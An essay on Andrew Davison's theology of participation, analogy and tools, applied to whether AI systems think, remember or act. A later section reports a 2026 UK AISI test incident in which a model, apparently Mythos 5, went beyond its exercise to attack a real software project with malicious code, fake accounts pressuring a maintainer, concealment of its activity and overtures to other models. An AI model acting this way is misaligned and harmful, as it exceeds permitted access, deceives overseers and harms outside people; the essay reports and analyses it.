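# Andrew Davison on participation in God and artificial minds

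## What does Davison mean by participation in God?

Andrew Davison is a theologian and Church of England priest who has been Regius Professor of Divinity at Oxford since September 2024. He earned a degree in chemistry and a doctorate in biochemistry at Oxford, then read theology at Cambridge. He wrote a second doctorate there on how the medieval thinkers Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274) and John Duns Scotus understood finitude. From 2014 to 2024 he held a Cambridge post in theology and the natural sciences. His University of Oxford profile page, *Professor Andrew Davison*, lists articles on machine learning from 2021 and 2024. He is a co-investigator on God and the Machine, a three-year project on theology and artificial intelligence that, according to the University of Oxford, begins in December 2026.

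The ideas Davison applies to machines come largely from Aquinas, and he set them out at length in an earlier book, *Participation in God* (2019). In the tradition he works in, to participate in something is to receive a share or likeness of it from a source that has it in its own right. Davison argues in the book that Christians should understand all of reality this way, as a matter of "sharing and receiving". The idea goes back to Plato, who held that a beautiful thing is beautiful because it shares in Beauty itself. Davison takes the broad picture from Plato and much of the detail from Aristotle, and he gives Aquinas the central place because Aquinas drew on both.

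The book has fifteen chapters in four parts. The first part covers the different ways God is the cause of the world. The second, shorter part is about language and includes a chapter on analogy, the use of one word in related but not identical senses. Davison then discusses Christ, human action, evil and redemption, and finishes with knowledge, love and ethics under the old headings of truth, beauty and goodness. His discussions of what it is to exist, to act and to know matter for what he later writes about machines.

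### Existing

In the *Summa theologiae*, Aquinas compares existence to fire. A burning log has fire without being fire, so it is on fire by participation. In the same way, he argues, a thing that has existence without being existence exists by participation. Creatures exist in this way, while God is being itself. Davison connects this with Exodus 3, where God tells Moses that his name is "I am".

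The contrast depends on separating what a thing is from the fact that it exists. One can say what a dodo is, for example, even though there are no dodos. In *Causality*, an encyclopaedia article on the history of the idea, Dodds explains that Aquinas puts two principles in every material creature. Its form makes it the kind of thing it is, such as a dog, and its act of existing makes it exist. Being a dog does not itself make the dog exist, so the dog has to receive its existence, whereas God, on this account, has being "from no one and nothing else", as Davison puts it.

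Davison therefore treats God's creation of the world out of nothing as a continuing relationship, rather than a past event after which the world carried on by itself. Aquinas distinguishes a builder, whose house remains after he leaves, from the sun, which lights the air only while it shines. Creatures depend on God as the lit air depends on the sun. Davison also compares creation to a song, which lasts only while someone sings it. Aquinas held that even a world with no beginning in time would be created, because it would still depend on God at every moment. The summary of Mars Hill Audio's (2021) interview with Davison similarly describes being as an "ongoing gift".

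Davison organises the details using Aristotle's four causes. "Cause" is broader here than in modern English and covers anything a thing depends on for being what it is. In Dodds's example of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, the marble is the material cause, the shape that makes the marble a statue is the formal cause, the sculptor is the efficient cause, and the sculptor's purpose in making it is the final cause. Davison holds that God is the efficient cause of creatures, as the agent who creates them; their formal cause, as the source of all their character; and their final cause, as the goal towards which they tend.

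God is a formal cause as the pattern that creatures resemble, not as the form inside the dog. Aquinas kept Aristotle's view that a thing's form belongs to the thing itself, but, as Dodds recounts, he added exemplar causes, which are ideas in the mind of God. Similarly, a house has its own structure but also follows a plan that the architect had in mind.

Davison denies that God is the material cause, or "stuff", of the world. This distinguishes participation from pantheism, the view that the world is God or a portion of God. The English word can mislead, because taking part can sound like taking a piece and leaving less behind. A creature's share in God is a likeness it receives, and God loses nothing in giving it. God and creatures also do not both draw on some third thing called "being" that stands above them, because for Davison nothing is more ultimate than God.

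Davison holds that everything in a creature comes from God except evil. Following Augustine and Aquinas, he treats evil as a lack of something that ought to be there, as blindness is a lack of sight.

### Acting

If creatures receive their existence from God at every moment, they presumably receive their power to act as well, so it may seem that God does everything. The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali accepted this, arguing that when fire touches cotton, God burns the cotton and the fire does nothing. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche held a similar view in the seventeenth century. At the other extreme, deists thought God started the world and then left it to run.

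Davison rejects both, using Aquinas's distinction between primary and secondary causes. God is the primary cause, the source of all action. Creatures are secondary causes, real causes that depend on God to act. Fire burns cotton, for example, and can do so because God gives it existence, its fiery nature and the exercise of its power. Aquinas says in the *Summa contra gentiles* that God and the natural agent each produce the whole effect, in different ways, rather than each contributing a part.

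God's action makes the action of creatures, including the fire, possible, so an increase in one takes nothing from the other. Theologians call this non-competition. People who hear this for the first time tend to find it evasive, because when two horses pull a barge, the more one pulls, the less is left for the other. But the horses are causes of the same kind working at the same level, and Davison insists that God is not "one more being among beings".

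The barge seems such a natural picture partly because early modern scientists narrowed the idea of a cause. Dodds describes how they dropped formal and final causes, which they could not measure, and limited efficient causes to the force or energy that moves bodies. For Aristotle, a person who gave advice was also an efficient cause, though advice is not a physical force. If every cause is a force, two causes of one effect have to divide it between them. The medieval account does not assume that every cause is a force. Still, this only removes a reason for thinking non-competition impossible. Whether it is true depends on whether there is a God of the kind Davison describes, and there is no independent argument for that here.

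For Davison, God acts through creatures out of generosity, since Aquinas held that God needs no helpers and wished to share with creatures the dignity of being causes. The exception for evil also applies to action. In a bad action, whatever is real and active comes from God, and the defect comes from the creature. Aquinas's example is a limp, in which the power of movement accounts for the walking and the crooked leg accounts for what is wrong with it. Davison also recognises instrumental causes, which help to produce an effect because an agent moves them to do so. These become important in his later work on machine learning.

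### Knowing

Davison also considers knowledge a kind of sharing. To know something is to share in it in the manner of a knower.

His example is an apple. When someone knows an apple, the apple is in some sense in that person's mind. On Aquinas's account, the mind has received the apple's form, which is what makes it an apple. In the fruit bowl that form exists in matter, so the apple has weight and will eventually rot. In the mind the same form exists without the apple's matter, in a way that suits a mind, so the mind does not become round, red or sweet. Medieval writers had a general rule that whatever a thing receives, it receives according to its own manner of being. Davison calls this the "modus principle" and applies it well beyond knowledge, including to goodness, grace and beauty.

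In this example, one form is present in two ways, so knowledge is a kind of union between the knower and the thing. The knower has more than a picture that happens to resemble an apple. Davison relates this to several verses from Genesis and Judges in which "to know" someone means to have sex with them.

Aquinas also describes how the mind receives the form. The outer senses take in the apple's colour, shape and smell. Imagination and memory keep an image of it. An active power of the intellect then draws out of that image what the thing is, and a receptive power takes in the result. For Aquinas, intellect is the power to grasp what things are, as distinct from sensing or reacting to them. A wasp can find a ripe apple by sensing sugar and reacting, without grasping what an apple is.

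For Davison, knowing involves participation in two ways. Someone who knows an apple shares in its form, and the apple has that form as a likeness of an idea in God. This makes Davison a realist, in that he thinks people discover what is true and good through "recognition and reception rather than invention or projection". He also thinks no one will fully understand even an apple, because the depth of things comes from God.

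A philosopher could reject much of this account. It requires that forms exist, and that they can exist both in fruit and in minds. Someone who thinks that an apple is an arrangement of molecules, and that knowing an apple means having a reliable internal model of it, will see no need for either claim. Davison spends little of the book arguing against this position. His stated method is to present the participatory view and let readers see its merits for themselves.

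### The image of God

In the first chapter of Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image, and theologians have long disagreed about what that means. Some identify the image with human capacities, above all intellect and freedom. Others hold a relational view, which the Swiss theologian Karl Barth did much to popularise in the twentieth century, that the image consists in humans' relationships with God and one another. Still others hold a functional view, based on the next words of the passage, where God gives human beings charge of the other animals. They take the image to be humans' role as God's deputies on earth.

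Davison treats the image of God as a matter of capacities, and the rest of his metaphysics helps explain why. If creatures resemble God through what they have received, then those with a special resemblance should have received something special. Aquinas likewise argues that all things resemble God by existing, some also by living, and some of those also by understanding. He reserves the word "image" for those that understand and says the others bear a "trace".

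Davison thinks that the relational and functional readings are compatible with this one. A creature can answer God, love a neighbour or look after the earth on God's behalf only if it has the power to understand and to choose. Capacities therefore come first, because they make relationships and tasks possible. People do acquire many of their capacities by growing up among others who speak to them, so a defender of the relational reading might reply that relationships come first. But being spoken to is not enough to produce these capacities, since a stone that people spoke to every day would not acquire any.

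In this debate, "functional" means carrying out a God-given role. It is unrelated to functionalism, the view in philosophy of mind that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. A theologian may hold either view without the other.

### Objections to the book

The publisher's page for Davison's book quotes warm reviews, including Simon Oliver's in *Modern Theology*, which calls it "a magnificent gift", and Clare Carlisle's in the *Times Literary Supplement*, which praises it as a synthesis of recent work on Aquinas. Publishers choose favourable passages to quote, so any criticism in the reviews would not appear there.

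David Brown (2019), reviewing *Participation in God* for the *Church Times*, was more critical, though he too admired its clarity and learning. He complained that Davison engages almost entirely with people who already agree with him. When Davison does take on an opponent, the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann, he dismisses as unchristian Moltmann's idea that God makes space for the world. Brown thought the same charge could be made against Davison, whose God seems unable to create anything radically unlike himself. Because Davison prefers exposition to argument, he mostly doesn't address this disagreement about what God could do.

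Brown also objected that it would be odd to make participation the foundation of all Christian thought if nothing in human experience reflects it. Davison does not discuss what such an experience might be. He later took up this objection in his article on participation for the *St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology*, along with one from nominalism. Nominalists hold that only individual things exist and that general words such as "good" or "horse" are names people apply to them. On this view, there is no goodness for good things to share in.

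The 2019 book already contains some of the material for a reply to Brown. Its last part is about the experiences of knowing, loving and finding things beautiful, and Davison describes each as receiving something that exceeds the person who receives it. But a reader who does not believe in participation has the same experiences and describes them differently. This seems hard to avoid, because if everything participates in God all the time, nobody has ever met a thing that does not, so there is nothing to compare the experience with.

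The nominalist objection is stronger against some parts of Davison's view than others. For Davison, the source is God and the patterns are God's ideas, so he does not need a Goodness that exists on its own. A nominalist who believed in God could agree that each individual thing depends on God for its existence. She would find it harder to accept that things are good by sharing in a likeness of God's goodness, and much harder to accept the apple example, in which one form has to be present both in the fruit and in the mind.

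### Computers

Davison's *Participation in God* is not about artificial intelligence, and its subject index has no entry for computers, machines or functionalism. We have to infer what it implies about a computer, but the first step is simple. According to Davison, everything about a creature except evil comes to it as a share from God. A computer exists, so it has received existence. It has a definite character, and when it runs it has real effects, so it is a secondary cause. It is an artefact, and in Aquinas's terms it is probably closer to the statue than to the dog, since its parts were things in their own right before anyone assembled them. But statues and the marble they are made of also participate in God, so being an artefact doesn't prevent a computer from doing so.

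Everything that exists participates in God, so participation alone cannot show whether a machine has an intellect. Stones, wasps and people all participate, but they differ in what they have received, and of the three, only people can grasp what an apple is. A computer participates in God too, whether or not it has received understanding.

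## In what sense can a computer be said to think or remember?

Soon after he took up his Cambridge post, Davison went to a series of conferences on AI. He later told Christ Church, Oxford, in *AI meets theology*, that computer scientists and humanities scholars at these conferences were in danger of talking past one another over words like "remember", "create" and "solve". The humanities scholars liked to point out that a computer does not do these things as a person does. Davison agreed, but he thought the words kept some of their meaning when applied to computers, unlike "bark", which has unconnected meanings for a dog and a tree.

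Davison took up the problem in *Machine Learning and Theological Traditions of Analogy* (2021), an article in the journal *Modern Theology*. He thinks it would be a mistake either to treat a machine's capacities as simply equivalent to human ones or to deny any connection. His middle way comes from writings on analogy by Aquinas and two later Catholic thinkers, the Italian cardinal Thomas de Vio Cajetan (1468–1534) and the Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez (1548–1617).

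Theology is relevant to how we describe computers because theologians have long had to explain how a word like "wise", which people learn by applying it to one another, could also be true of God. Davison calls the difference between creature and creator the widest there is. He thinks the difference between people and the computers they make is a "more mundane case" by comparison.

### Healthy dogs and healthy food

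In *On the Principles of Nature*, Aquinas calls a word univocal when it has the same definition each time, as "animal" does when applied to a man and a donkey. A word is equivocal when only the sound is the same, as when "dog" means both an animal that barks and a star. Analogical words fall between the two, with meanings that are different but related.

The standard medieval example was the word "healthy". A dog can be called healthy, and so can its food and its urine, which doctors examined for signs of illness. Only the dog actually has health. Its food is healthy because it helps to cause health, and its urine because it is a sign of health. Nobody could explain what healthy food is without mentioning an animal's health, so the dog's health is the primary case and the others depend on it.

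A chatbot might bring up a nut allergy that its user mentioned a month ago, and she might say that it "remembered". (This example is not Davison's.) She may be using the word as we use "healthy" of dog food, which has no health itself but helps to keep a dog healthy. Her own remembering is the primary case. She stretches the word to cover the software because its record helps her to remember, or saves her the trouble, as she might say that her diary remembers birthdays for her. If this is all she means, she is using the word properly, and the machine itself need not remember anything.

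For Aquinas, calling God wise means more than this. If "wise" worked exactly like "healthy", it might mean only that God causes wisdom in people. In the *Summa theologiae*, under the heading *Whether what is said of God and of creatures is univocally predicated*, he argues that the perfections of creatures exist beforehand in God, who causes them. So both God and a wise person really have wisdom, though not in the same way. He also denies that such words are equivocal, because then no one could argue from creatures to any conclusion about God, since the key word would change its meaning partway through the argument. Similarly, a person who hears that the chatbot remembered the allergy learns something about the chatbot, which would be impossible if "remembered" had nothing to do with ordinary remembering.

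### Cajetan and Suárez

Aquinas wrote little about analogy as such. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Analogy*, he used divisions and examples that his readers already knew, and these varied from work to work. Cajetan tried to organize the subject in *The Analogy of Names*, a short treatise written in 1498.

Cajetan's "analogy of attribution" covers words like "healthy", where only the primary thing has the quality in itself. His "analogy of proportionality" covers likenesses between two relations. A common example was the word "principle", in its old sense of a starting point. A point is to a line as a spring is to a river, so both are principles, although a point and a spring have hardly anything else in common. Cajetan thought that only proportionality was analogy in the strict sense. He also distinguished proper proportionality, where the word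 really fits both things, from improper proportionality, which is metaphor, as when medieval writers said that a meadow in flower was smiling.

The chatbot seems to pass the test for proportionality, since its stored record is to its later reply as a woman's memory is to what she later says. But many other things pass too. The notches on a shepherd's tally stick have much the same relation to the number of sheep he later reports, and few people would say that the stick remembers. Proportionality therefore does not settle whether "remember" properly fits the chatbot or fits it only as "smiling" fits the meadow.

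Suárez thought that a thing could have a quality in itself and still have it in a secondary way, because it depends on something else for it. The main example is existence, which a creature really has, but only because God gives it. In such cases the likeness is in the things themselves, whatever people call them. If "remember" worked like this, the chatbot would have a real capacity of its own that deserved to be called memory, though a lesser one that it owed to the people who built it. This is a much larger claim than the one about dog food, and one would have to examine the machine, not the way people talk about it, to find out whether it was true.

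Scholars still argue about whether Cajetan understood Aquinas. *The Scholastic Doctrine of Analogy* (Danby-Smith, 1969) discusses the well-known critic Ralph McInerny, who held that analogy is a matter of logic, meaning how words signify. On that view, Cajetan was wrong to sort analogies by whether each thing has the quality in itself. Others, notably Joshua Hochschild, defend Cajetan. Davison probably doesn't need to settle this dispute, since he uses the medieval authors for the variety of their accounts.

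### What the likeness rests on

Davison arranges these accounts by what is supposed to justify the analogy. He begins with those that depend mostly on the speaker's ingenuity in using a word outside its usual context. He then turns to accounts that justify the word by a real connection between human beings and computers. The connection may be direct, because human beings make computers, or it may depend on something "more ultimate still" to which both are related.

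Metaphor "makes weak claims", Davison writes, because it rests at least as much on the speaker's cleverness as on anything the two things compared share. Tang (2025) quotes this remark in *Thomas Aquinas, Artificial Intelligence, and AI-Generated Music* and connects it with Cajetan's improper proportionality. A listener who says that a program "poured its heart out" in a song has made a neat comparison but said very little about the program.

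Tang goes further and proposes that the creativity of computers participates in God's wider work of creation. Davison has been more guarded about the word "create". In Westminster Abbey's *The Theology of Artificial Intelligence Q&A* (2025), he told school students that, generally speaking, AI "just stirs the pot". He allowed that it might find connections nobody had noticed before, and that a computer might attempt what Mozart would have written if he had tried to be Beethoven.

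People literally make computers, and this gives a firmer basis than metaphor for saying that computers think or remember. Aquinas held that every agent produces something like itself. Davison made a similar point in his 2025 Westminster Abbey lecture, *The Theology of Artificial Intelligence*, remarking that people tend to pass on what they are to what they make. He drew the uncomfortable conclusion that machines may also carry traces of their makers' sinful impulses.

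A made thing can resemble its maker without sharing the maker's abilities. Aquinas distinguished causes that pass on their own nature in full, as human parents do, from causes whose effects resemble them only in part. Engineers are related to their computers in the second way. People who can tell the time make clocks, and we say that a clock "tells" the time, but the clock has only its maker's design and does not know the time. A computer has also received a design, and a language model has received patterns from an enormous amount of human writing as well, which makes the likeness closer and more detailed than a clock's. The fact that people made the model does not settle whether it has received any share in the abilities of the people who did the writing.

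Davison says in *Participation in the Christian Doctrinal and Philosophical Tradition* (2024) that creatures are like God but God is not like creatures, just as a statue is like the person it portrays but not the reverse. He doesn't apply this to computers there, but the same seems true of their likeness to people. The word "computer" used to mean a person who did calculations for a living. If human beings are the original and machines the likeness, then describing human memory as a kind of data storage gets the comparison backwards.

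### Where participation comes in

In the same 2025 lecture, Davison said that the ability to make AI systems is an important expression of people being in the image of "God the great Maker". In his view, people make things because they have received the power to do so from God. Towards the end of the 2021 article, he asks about the origin in God of all the capacities he has discussed.

In *Analogy*, a chapter of his 2019 book, Davison follows Aquinas in holding that the perfections people name in creatures are in God first, and that God is their cause. In a 2024 encyclopaedia article, he adds that an analogy in speech rests on an analogy in being. People can use the word "justice" of God because human justice comes from God and bears some likeness to him. If this account of participation is extended to machines, a person's knowledge is a received likeness of God's knowledge, and whatever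 a computer has that is at all like knowledge comes from the same source. The two would resemble each other partly because each resembles God, just as two portraits may look alike because they show the same woman.

If people and computers have a shared source in God, the likeness between them would be more than a figure of speech or a side effect of engineering. But we cannot infer from a shared source what a computer has received, just as we cannot judge the quality of two portraits from the fact that they show the same person.

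The account also suits some words better than others. Davison restricts it to perfections, such as justice and giving, which are more true of God than of creatures. "Know" and "wise" fit easily, as does "create", since Christians think that God creates in a fuller sense than any artist. "Solve" is awkward, because God presumably never has an unsolved problem. "Remember" is somewhere in the middle. It seems to imply a past that is gone, which does not fit Aquinas's God, who is outside time. But the Augustinian tradition counts memory, with intellect and will, among the ways in which human beings are the image of God. "Solve" and "remember", two of the three words that started the discussion, therefore need further argument before the appeal to God can support them.

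The fact that "wise" can apply to both human beings and God is not a good reason to conclude that "think" can apply to both human beings and computers, even if computers are much closer to us than God is. I don't think Davison needs this argument.

On this view, the word "wise" applies even to God because God has more wisdom than anyone. A dog and its food are both created things, and are much more like each other than either is like God, but the food has no health.

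### What follows from using the word

Peter of Spain, the author of a thirteenth-century logic textbook, showed how analogical words can mislead. If only animals are healthy, and a patient's urine is healthy, then the urine must be an animal. A similar argument about the chatbot sounds more plausible. Whatever remembers a conversation was once aware of it; the chatbot remembers the conversation; therefore the chatbot was once aware of it. But if the chatbot "remembers" only in an extended sense, this argument fails for the same reason.

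Cajetan allowed analogical words in arguments as long as the conclusion relies only on the respect in which the two things are proportionally alike. A user who says a chatbot "remembered my allergy" can reasonably conclude that it will leave walnuts out of her next recipe, because the comparison was about keeping information and using it later. The comparison doesn't justify concluding that the chatbot recalls being told about the allergy.

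Duns Scotus would have pressed Davison harder. In his later work, Scotus argued that a word has a single meaning if affirming and denying it of the same thing produces a contradiction. A computer scientist might say that the chatbot remembers the allergy, while a literary scholar says it does not. If she means that the system stored and retrieved the information, and he means that nothing in the system recalls the conversation, then both can be right. Their claims do not contradict each other, so the two are talking past one another.

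A follower of Scotus might then suggest a simpler solution than Davison's. We could define "remember" as keeping something from the past and using it later, and apply the word in that one sense to people and machines alike. Davison could answer that this thin definition also covers a tally stick and leaves out most of what the literary scholar cares about. That seems a fair answer, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong, and an engineer may need nothing more.

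Even if a computer could be said to remember in the full sense, it would not follow that it can think. Aquinas believed that dogs and other animals share the power of memory with humans but lack intellect. Thinking, in his sense, requires intellect, the power to grasp what things are. Analogy can explain why it makes sense to say that a chess program is thinking while it searches for a move, but analogy cannot show that the program grasps what chess is.

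Davison himself said in the 2025 lecture that computers manage to do what people use intelligence to do "even though they are not" intelligent. This view fits the model of healthy food, in which the word applies but the quality is missing. It is harder to combine with Suárez's model, in which the lesser thing really has some of the quality, because a computer with no understanding has no lesser, borrowed understanding either.

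## Does artificial intelligence act, or do people act with it?

Davison says computers are not intelligent, so he thinks the intelligence people see in their output must come from the people who make and use them. In *Tools are for the worker* (2024), he describes machine learning as an instrumental cause. An instrument, he writes, by definition acts only because an agent moves it. The one who moves it is the principal agent, like a sculptor carving with a chisel.

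The article draws on Aquinas and his later followers. Davison sets out six features of instruments and uses them to describe machine learning, treating human makers and users as primary. He then discusses further distinctions between kinds of instrumental cause. He told Christ Church, Oxford that he had been preparing a book on mediation (how one thing acts through another) when he saw that Aquinas's ideas about tools might apply to AI. He liked that Aquinas keeps tools subordinate but is still "warm and generous" about what they contribute.

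Davison's six features are his own selection from this tradition. Aquinas never wrote a treatise on tools. He mostly discussed them to explain something else, such as how the water of baptism could give grace, but his scattered remarks fit together fairly well.

### The axe and the bench

In the *Summa theologiae*, Aquinas says that an axe has two actions. It cuts by its own sharpness. It also makes a bench, but only through the carpenter's art, since nothing about the axe itself is specific to benches. The axe makes the bench by cutting, so both actions happen in the same strokes.

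The axe therefore has to contribute something. Aquinas remarks that if a tool did nothing by its own nature, there would be no point in using it, and no reason to choose one tool over another. Aristotle had similarly said that nobody could make a saw out of wool.

When a carpenter makes a bench with an axe, the bench resembles the plan in the carpenter's mind, not the axe. Aquinas uses this resemblance to distinguish principal causes from instruments. Fire is a principal cause because it heats a pan by its own heat and makes the pan hot like itself. An instrument's effect resembles the instrument's user instead. The axe also has the power to make benches only while the carpenter is using it, though it stays sharp when it is hanging on the wall.

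In *Aquinas on Whether Guns Kill People*, the theologian Stevenson explains that chopping starts in the craftsman but takes its form from the axe. He applies this to weapons by comparing two attacks on children at elementary schools on 14 December 2012. In Connecticut, a man with a semi-automatic rifle killed 20 children and six staff. In central China, a man with a knife injured 22 children, none of whom died. Stevenson considers both the attacker and the weapon true causes of what happened, although only the attacker could intend it.

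Davison likewise said in his 2025 Westminster Abbey lecture that a tool leaves a trace of its nature on what people make with it. Some of Michelangelo's unfinished statues still show the parallel grooves of a toothed chisel. Earlier in the lecture, though not as an example of this point, Davison had described AI systems that recognised the faces of some racial groups, and some kinds of voice, better than others. A user with no prejudice may still get a prejudiced result from such a tool.

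Tools also let people do things they otherwise could not. Davison mentioned the scrolls of Herculaneum, which the eruption of Vesuvius turned into lumps of carbon. Scholars destroyed many by trying to unroll them. They can now scan a scroll, use AI to trace the layers inside it, and read texts that nobody has read since the eruption.

In the Christ Church, Oxford interview, Davison summed up the theory by saying that instruments "don't act; we act with them". This goes further than Aquinas, who gives the axe an action of its own. Davison immediately added that in a sense the chisel does produce the statue, though it is truer to say that the sculptor does. He presumably means that a tool never starts anything. He told Westminster Abbey's students that AI systems "don't act of their own accord", which is closer to Aquinas's view.

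### Extended intelligence

Some Swiss theologians, philosophers and computer scientists who worked with Davison pointed out to him that "artificial intelligence" was only one of the names suggested early in the field's history. Davison would have preferred "extended intelligence", because "the intelligent thing in the room is still the human being". On this view, a person who uses a chatbot extends her own intelligence, much as a person who uses a telescope extends her own sight without the telescope itself seeing.

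The name suits the way Davison uses chatbots. He asks them about French words and verbs, and he also has a human French teacher. In 2025 he told Westminster Abbey's students that a chatbot gave an interesting answer perhaps seven to nine times out of ten and rubbish the rest of the time, so it was most useful to people who already knew enough to notice the rubbish. Such people use their own intelligence when they judge the answers. The name fits less well when someone asks for a translation from a language she cannot read. She gets what she wanted but cannot judge it, and it is hard to see which part of her intelligence the machine has extended.

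"Tools are for the worker" is also a moral claim. Davison quotes Aquinas as saying that the care people put into making a tool should be for the sake of whoever will use it. He concludes that people should develop AI to serve human goals, and that workers should not exist for their tools. Elsewhere in the lecture he worries about badly paid workers in poorer countries who prepare training data, and about social media companies that use AI to capture and profit from people's attention. In the first case, workers seem to serve a tool. In the second, the worker that the tool serves is the company rather than the person scrolling, so Davison's principle needs a further account of whose goals should count.

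### Who is to blame?

Davison also uses the idea of a tool to argue that AI systems have no moral responsibility. "We do things with them", he told Westminster Abbey's students, so responsibility always comes back to the person who chose to use them. If an army's AI weapon killed a civilian, he says, nobody could excuse himself by saying that the computer did it. (Davison leaves open whether such weapons should kill anyone at all.) People would ask whether someone had made a mistake or designed the system badly, and Davison thinks that courts are good at working this out.

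Davison is surely right that blaming the weapon would be useless. A weapon cannot feel guilty or make amends, and blaming it would excuse everyone else. But it doesn't follow that someone will always be to blame. A commander might use a well-tested weapon with great care, its designers might have done everything they reasonably could, and it might still kill a civilian. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Davison could answer that anyone who uses a weapon with a known error rate accepts that rate. This is often a good answer, but it makes the commander responsible for taking a risk, which is different from being responsible for a killing.

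The argument also doesn't show that AI systems never act. A person can be responsible for what someone or something else did. If a dog bites a postman, the law holds the owner responsible, though the dog bit him. Similarly, employers often have to pay for harm that their employees do.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated cause and blame separately. They rated an AI system described as an "agentic tool" as more of a cause of the outcome than its human user, with averages of about 68 and 57. Their blame ratings showed no significant overall difference between the two. The ratings varied greatly between two versions of the case, so the averages may obscure large differences. But if Davison is right that the blame belongs to people alone, many participants seem to have wrongly assigned some of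 it to the AI.

### Creatures under God and tools under people

A creature needs God in order to act and a tool needs a user, but these are different kinds of dependence, even though Aquinas says in *On the Power of God* that every agent is an instrument of God's power. Fire, as a secondary cause, burns cotton by a heat that it really has, whereas a carpenter directs the axe only while he works and gives it no lasting share of his art.

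A computer is both a creature under God and a tool that people use. As a creature, it warms the room whether or not anyone wants it to, but on Davison's account it writes a letter only because someone is using it to write one. A theologian can therefore say that a computer is a real cause under God without saying that it is an agent in its own right among human beings. Davison treats it only as a tool in relation to people.

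The difference matters because only God's action is non-competitive with that of creatures. Engineers, users and computers are all creatures. A program will keep running if its engineers or users fall asleep or misunderstand what it is doing, but nothing could continue for a moment without God. We therefore cannot assume that people are fully the agents of what a machine does, however much it does. If someone types a single request and a system works on it for three days, she may have contributed very little to most of the work.

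### The attack in July 2026

An axe needs a person to guide every stroke, whereas many AI systems now accept a task and carry out a long series of steps, choosing each one based on the last. Computer scientists call such systems "agents", but being called agents does not by itself make them principal agents in Aquinas's sense.

Some writers still class AI systems as tools. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a law article, defines an "autonomous tool" as a device of human origin that performs a useful task without oversight. Wild honeybees do not qualify because no human created them, nor do farmed bees, because they need oversight. This definition depends on the device's origin, while Davison's depends on what moves it while it works, which is harder to establish when nobody is watching the device.

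The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026 it gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. During the exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

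According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the model first researched the project's maintainers. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other models working on the same exercise, and some later models found and used the accounts it had left behind. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no real-world harm.

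The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and models took unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a figure also reported in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nobody had told the model either to deceive anyone or not to, and the testers had deliberately left it connected to the internet with its maker's safety filters off.

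The institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, describes the model as having "decided to attempt" the attack. The wording does not prove much about whether the model itself acted. No one would write that about an axe, but people do say that a chess program decides to move its queen.

### Can the model still be a tool?

A defender of Davison can point out that people started all of this. Anthropic trained the model. UK AISI wrote the task, opened the internet connection and started the runs, and its staff ended them all within an hour of the security alert. The institute accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and it is tightening its monitoring and control of internet access. Its investigators asked much the same questions Davison would ask about the weapon, and they found human mistakes to correct.

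Aquinas also considered cases in which something without reason takes clever intermediate steps. He describes a hound chasing a stag to a place where the road divides into three. The hound sniffs the first road and then the second, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas denies that the hound reasons or chooses. He compares it to an arrow, which flies straight to the target as though it knew the way because an archer aimed it, and to a clock, which moves in an orderly way because of the clockmaker's skill. He thinks the hound behaves intelligently because of the wisdom of God, who made it. A defender could likewise say that Mythos 5 behaves intelligently because of the wisdom of its engineers.

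But the archer was aiming at the target, whereas nobody at Anthropic or the institute was aiming at the maintainer. If the model was their instrument, its effects should resemble their plan, as a bench resembles the carpenter's plan. The testers planned for the model to find some data on a simulated network, and they had no plan that resembled the fake accounts.

The defender might reply that the tricks were still human, because the model learned from human writing, some of it about fraud. This seems plausible, but the people who wrote about fraud were not using Mythos 5, and its users did not intend any fraud. In Aquinas's example, the carpenter both has the art and swings the axe. Here the art came from one group of people and the task from another, and no person combined them.

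Another reply is that the attack was a malfunction, like the crooked cut of a bent saw. This has some support, since in a number of runs a faulty prompt made it appear that the task could not be solved without going out of bounds. But UK AISI found that the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and it gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. If this was a malfunction, it was one that left the model quite able to fit means to ends. (The institute could not tell how far the model had taken the original exercise for fiction.)

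The makers can't fully explain a model's behaviour either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which its models gained access to outside systems during tests after someone had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In one of these cases, Mythos 5 showed biased reasoning. Anthropic searched the model's training for the cause and "could not identify a single root cause". A saw doesn't become an agent because the carpenter doesn't know why it pulls to the left. But the instrumental account is supposed to explain what a tool produces by what its user is doing with it, and in these cases the users' actions explain rather little.

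The axe may be the wrong comparison. Aquinas says that a craftsman moves an axe by pushing it, a rider moves a horse through its appetites, and a master moves a servant through the servant's will. The horse and the servant are instruments that also move themselves. Mythos 5 resembles the horse in some ways, since a horse goes where the rider directs it but finds its own footing and occasionally bolts. We would hold the rider responsible for much of what the horse did, but we would still regard bolting as the horse's own act.

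Davison cannot easily accept this comparison. A horse wants things and is aware of its surroundings, but he told Westminster Abbey's students that in an AI system there is "no thing there that knows anything". He seems to need another kind of instrument, one that selects its own steps towards a goal without wanting or knowing anything.

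## Can a machine understand or have a mind, and where does Davison part from functionalism?

Davison denies that chatbots understand things, but not because he has caught them making mistakes. In May 2024 he questioned "Justin", a chatbot that explained and defended Roman Catholic teaching. Davison (2024) reported in *AI-generated theology is not the real thing* that its theology was almost faultless. He nevertheless concluded that artificial intelligence "doesn't understand anything".

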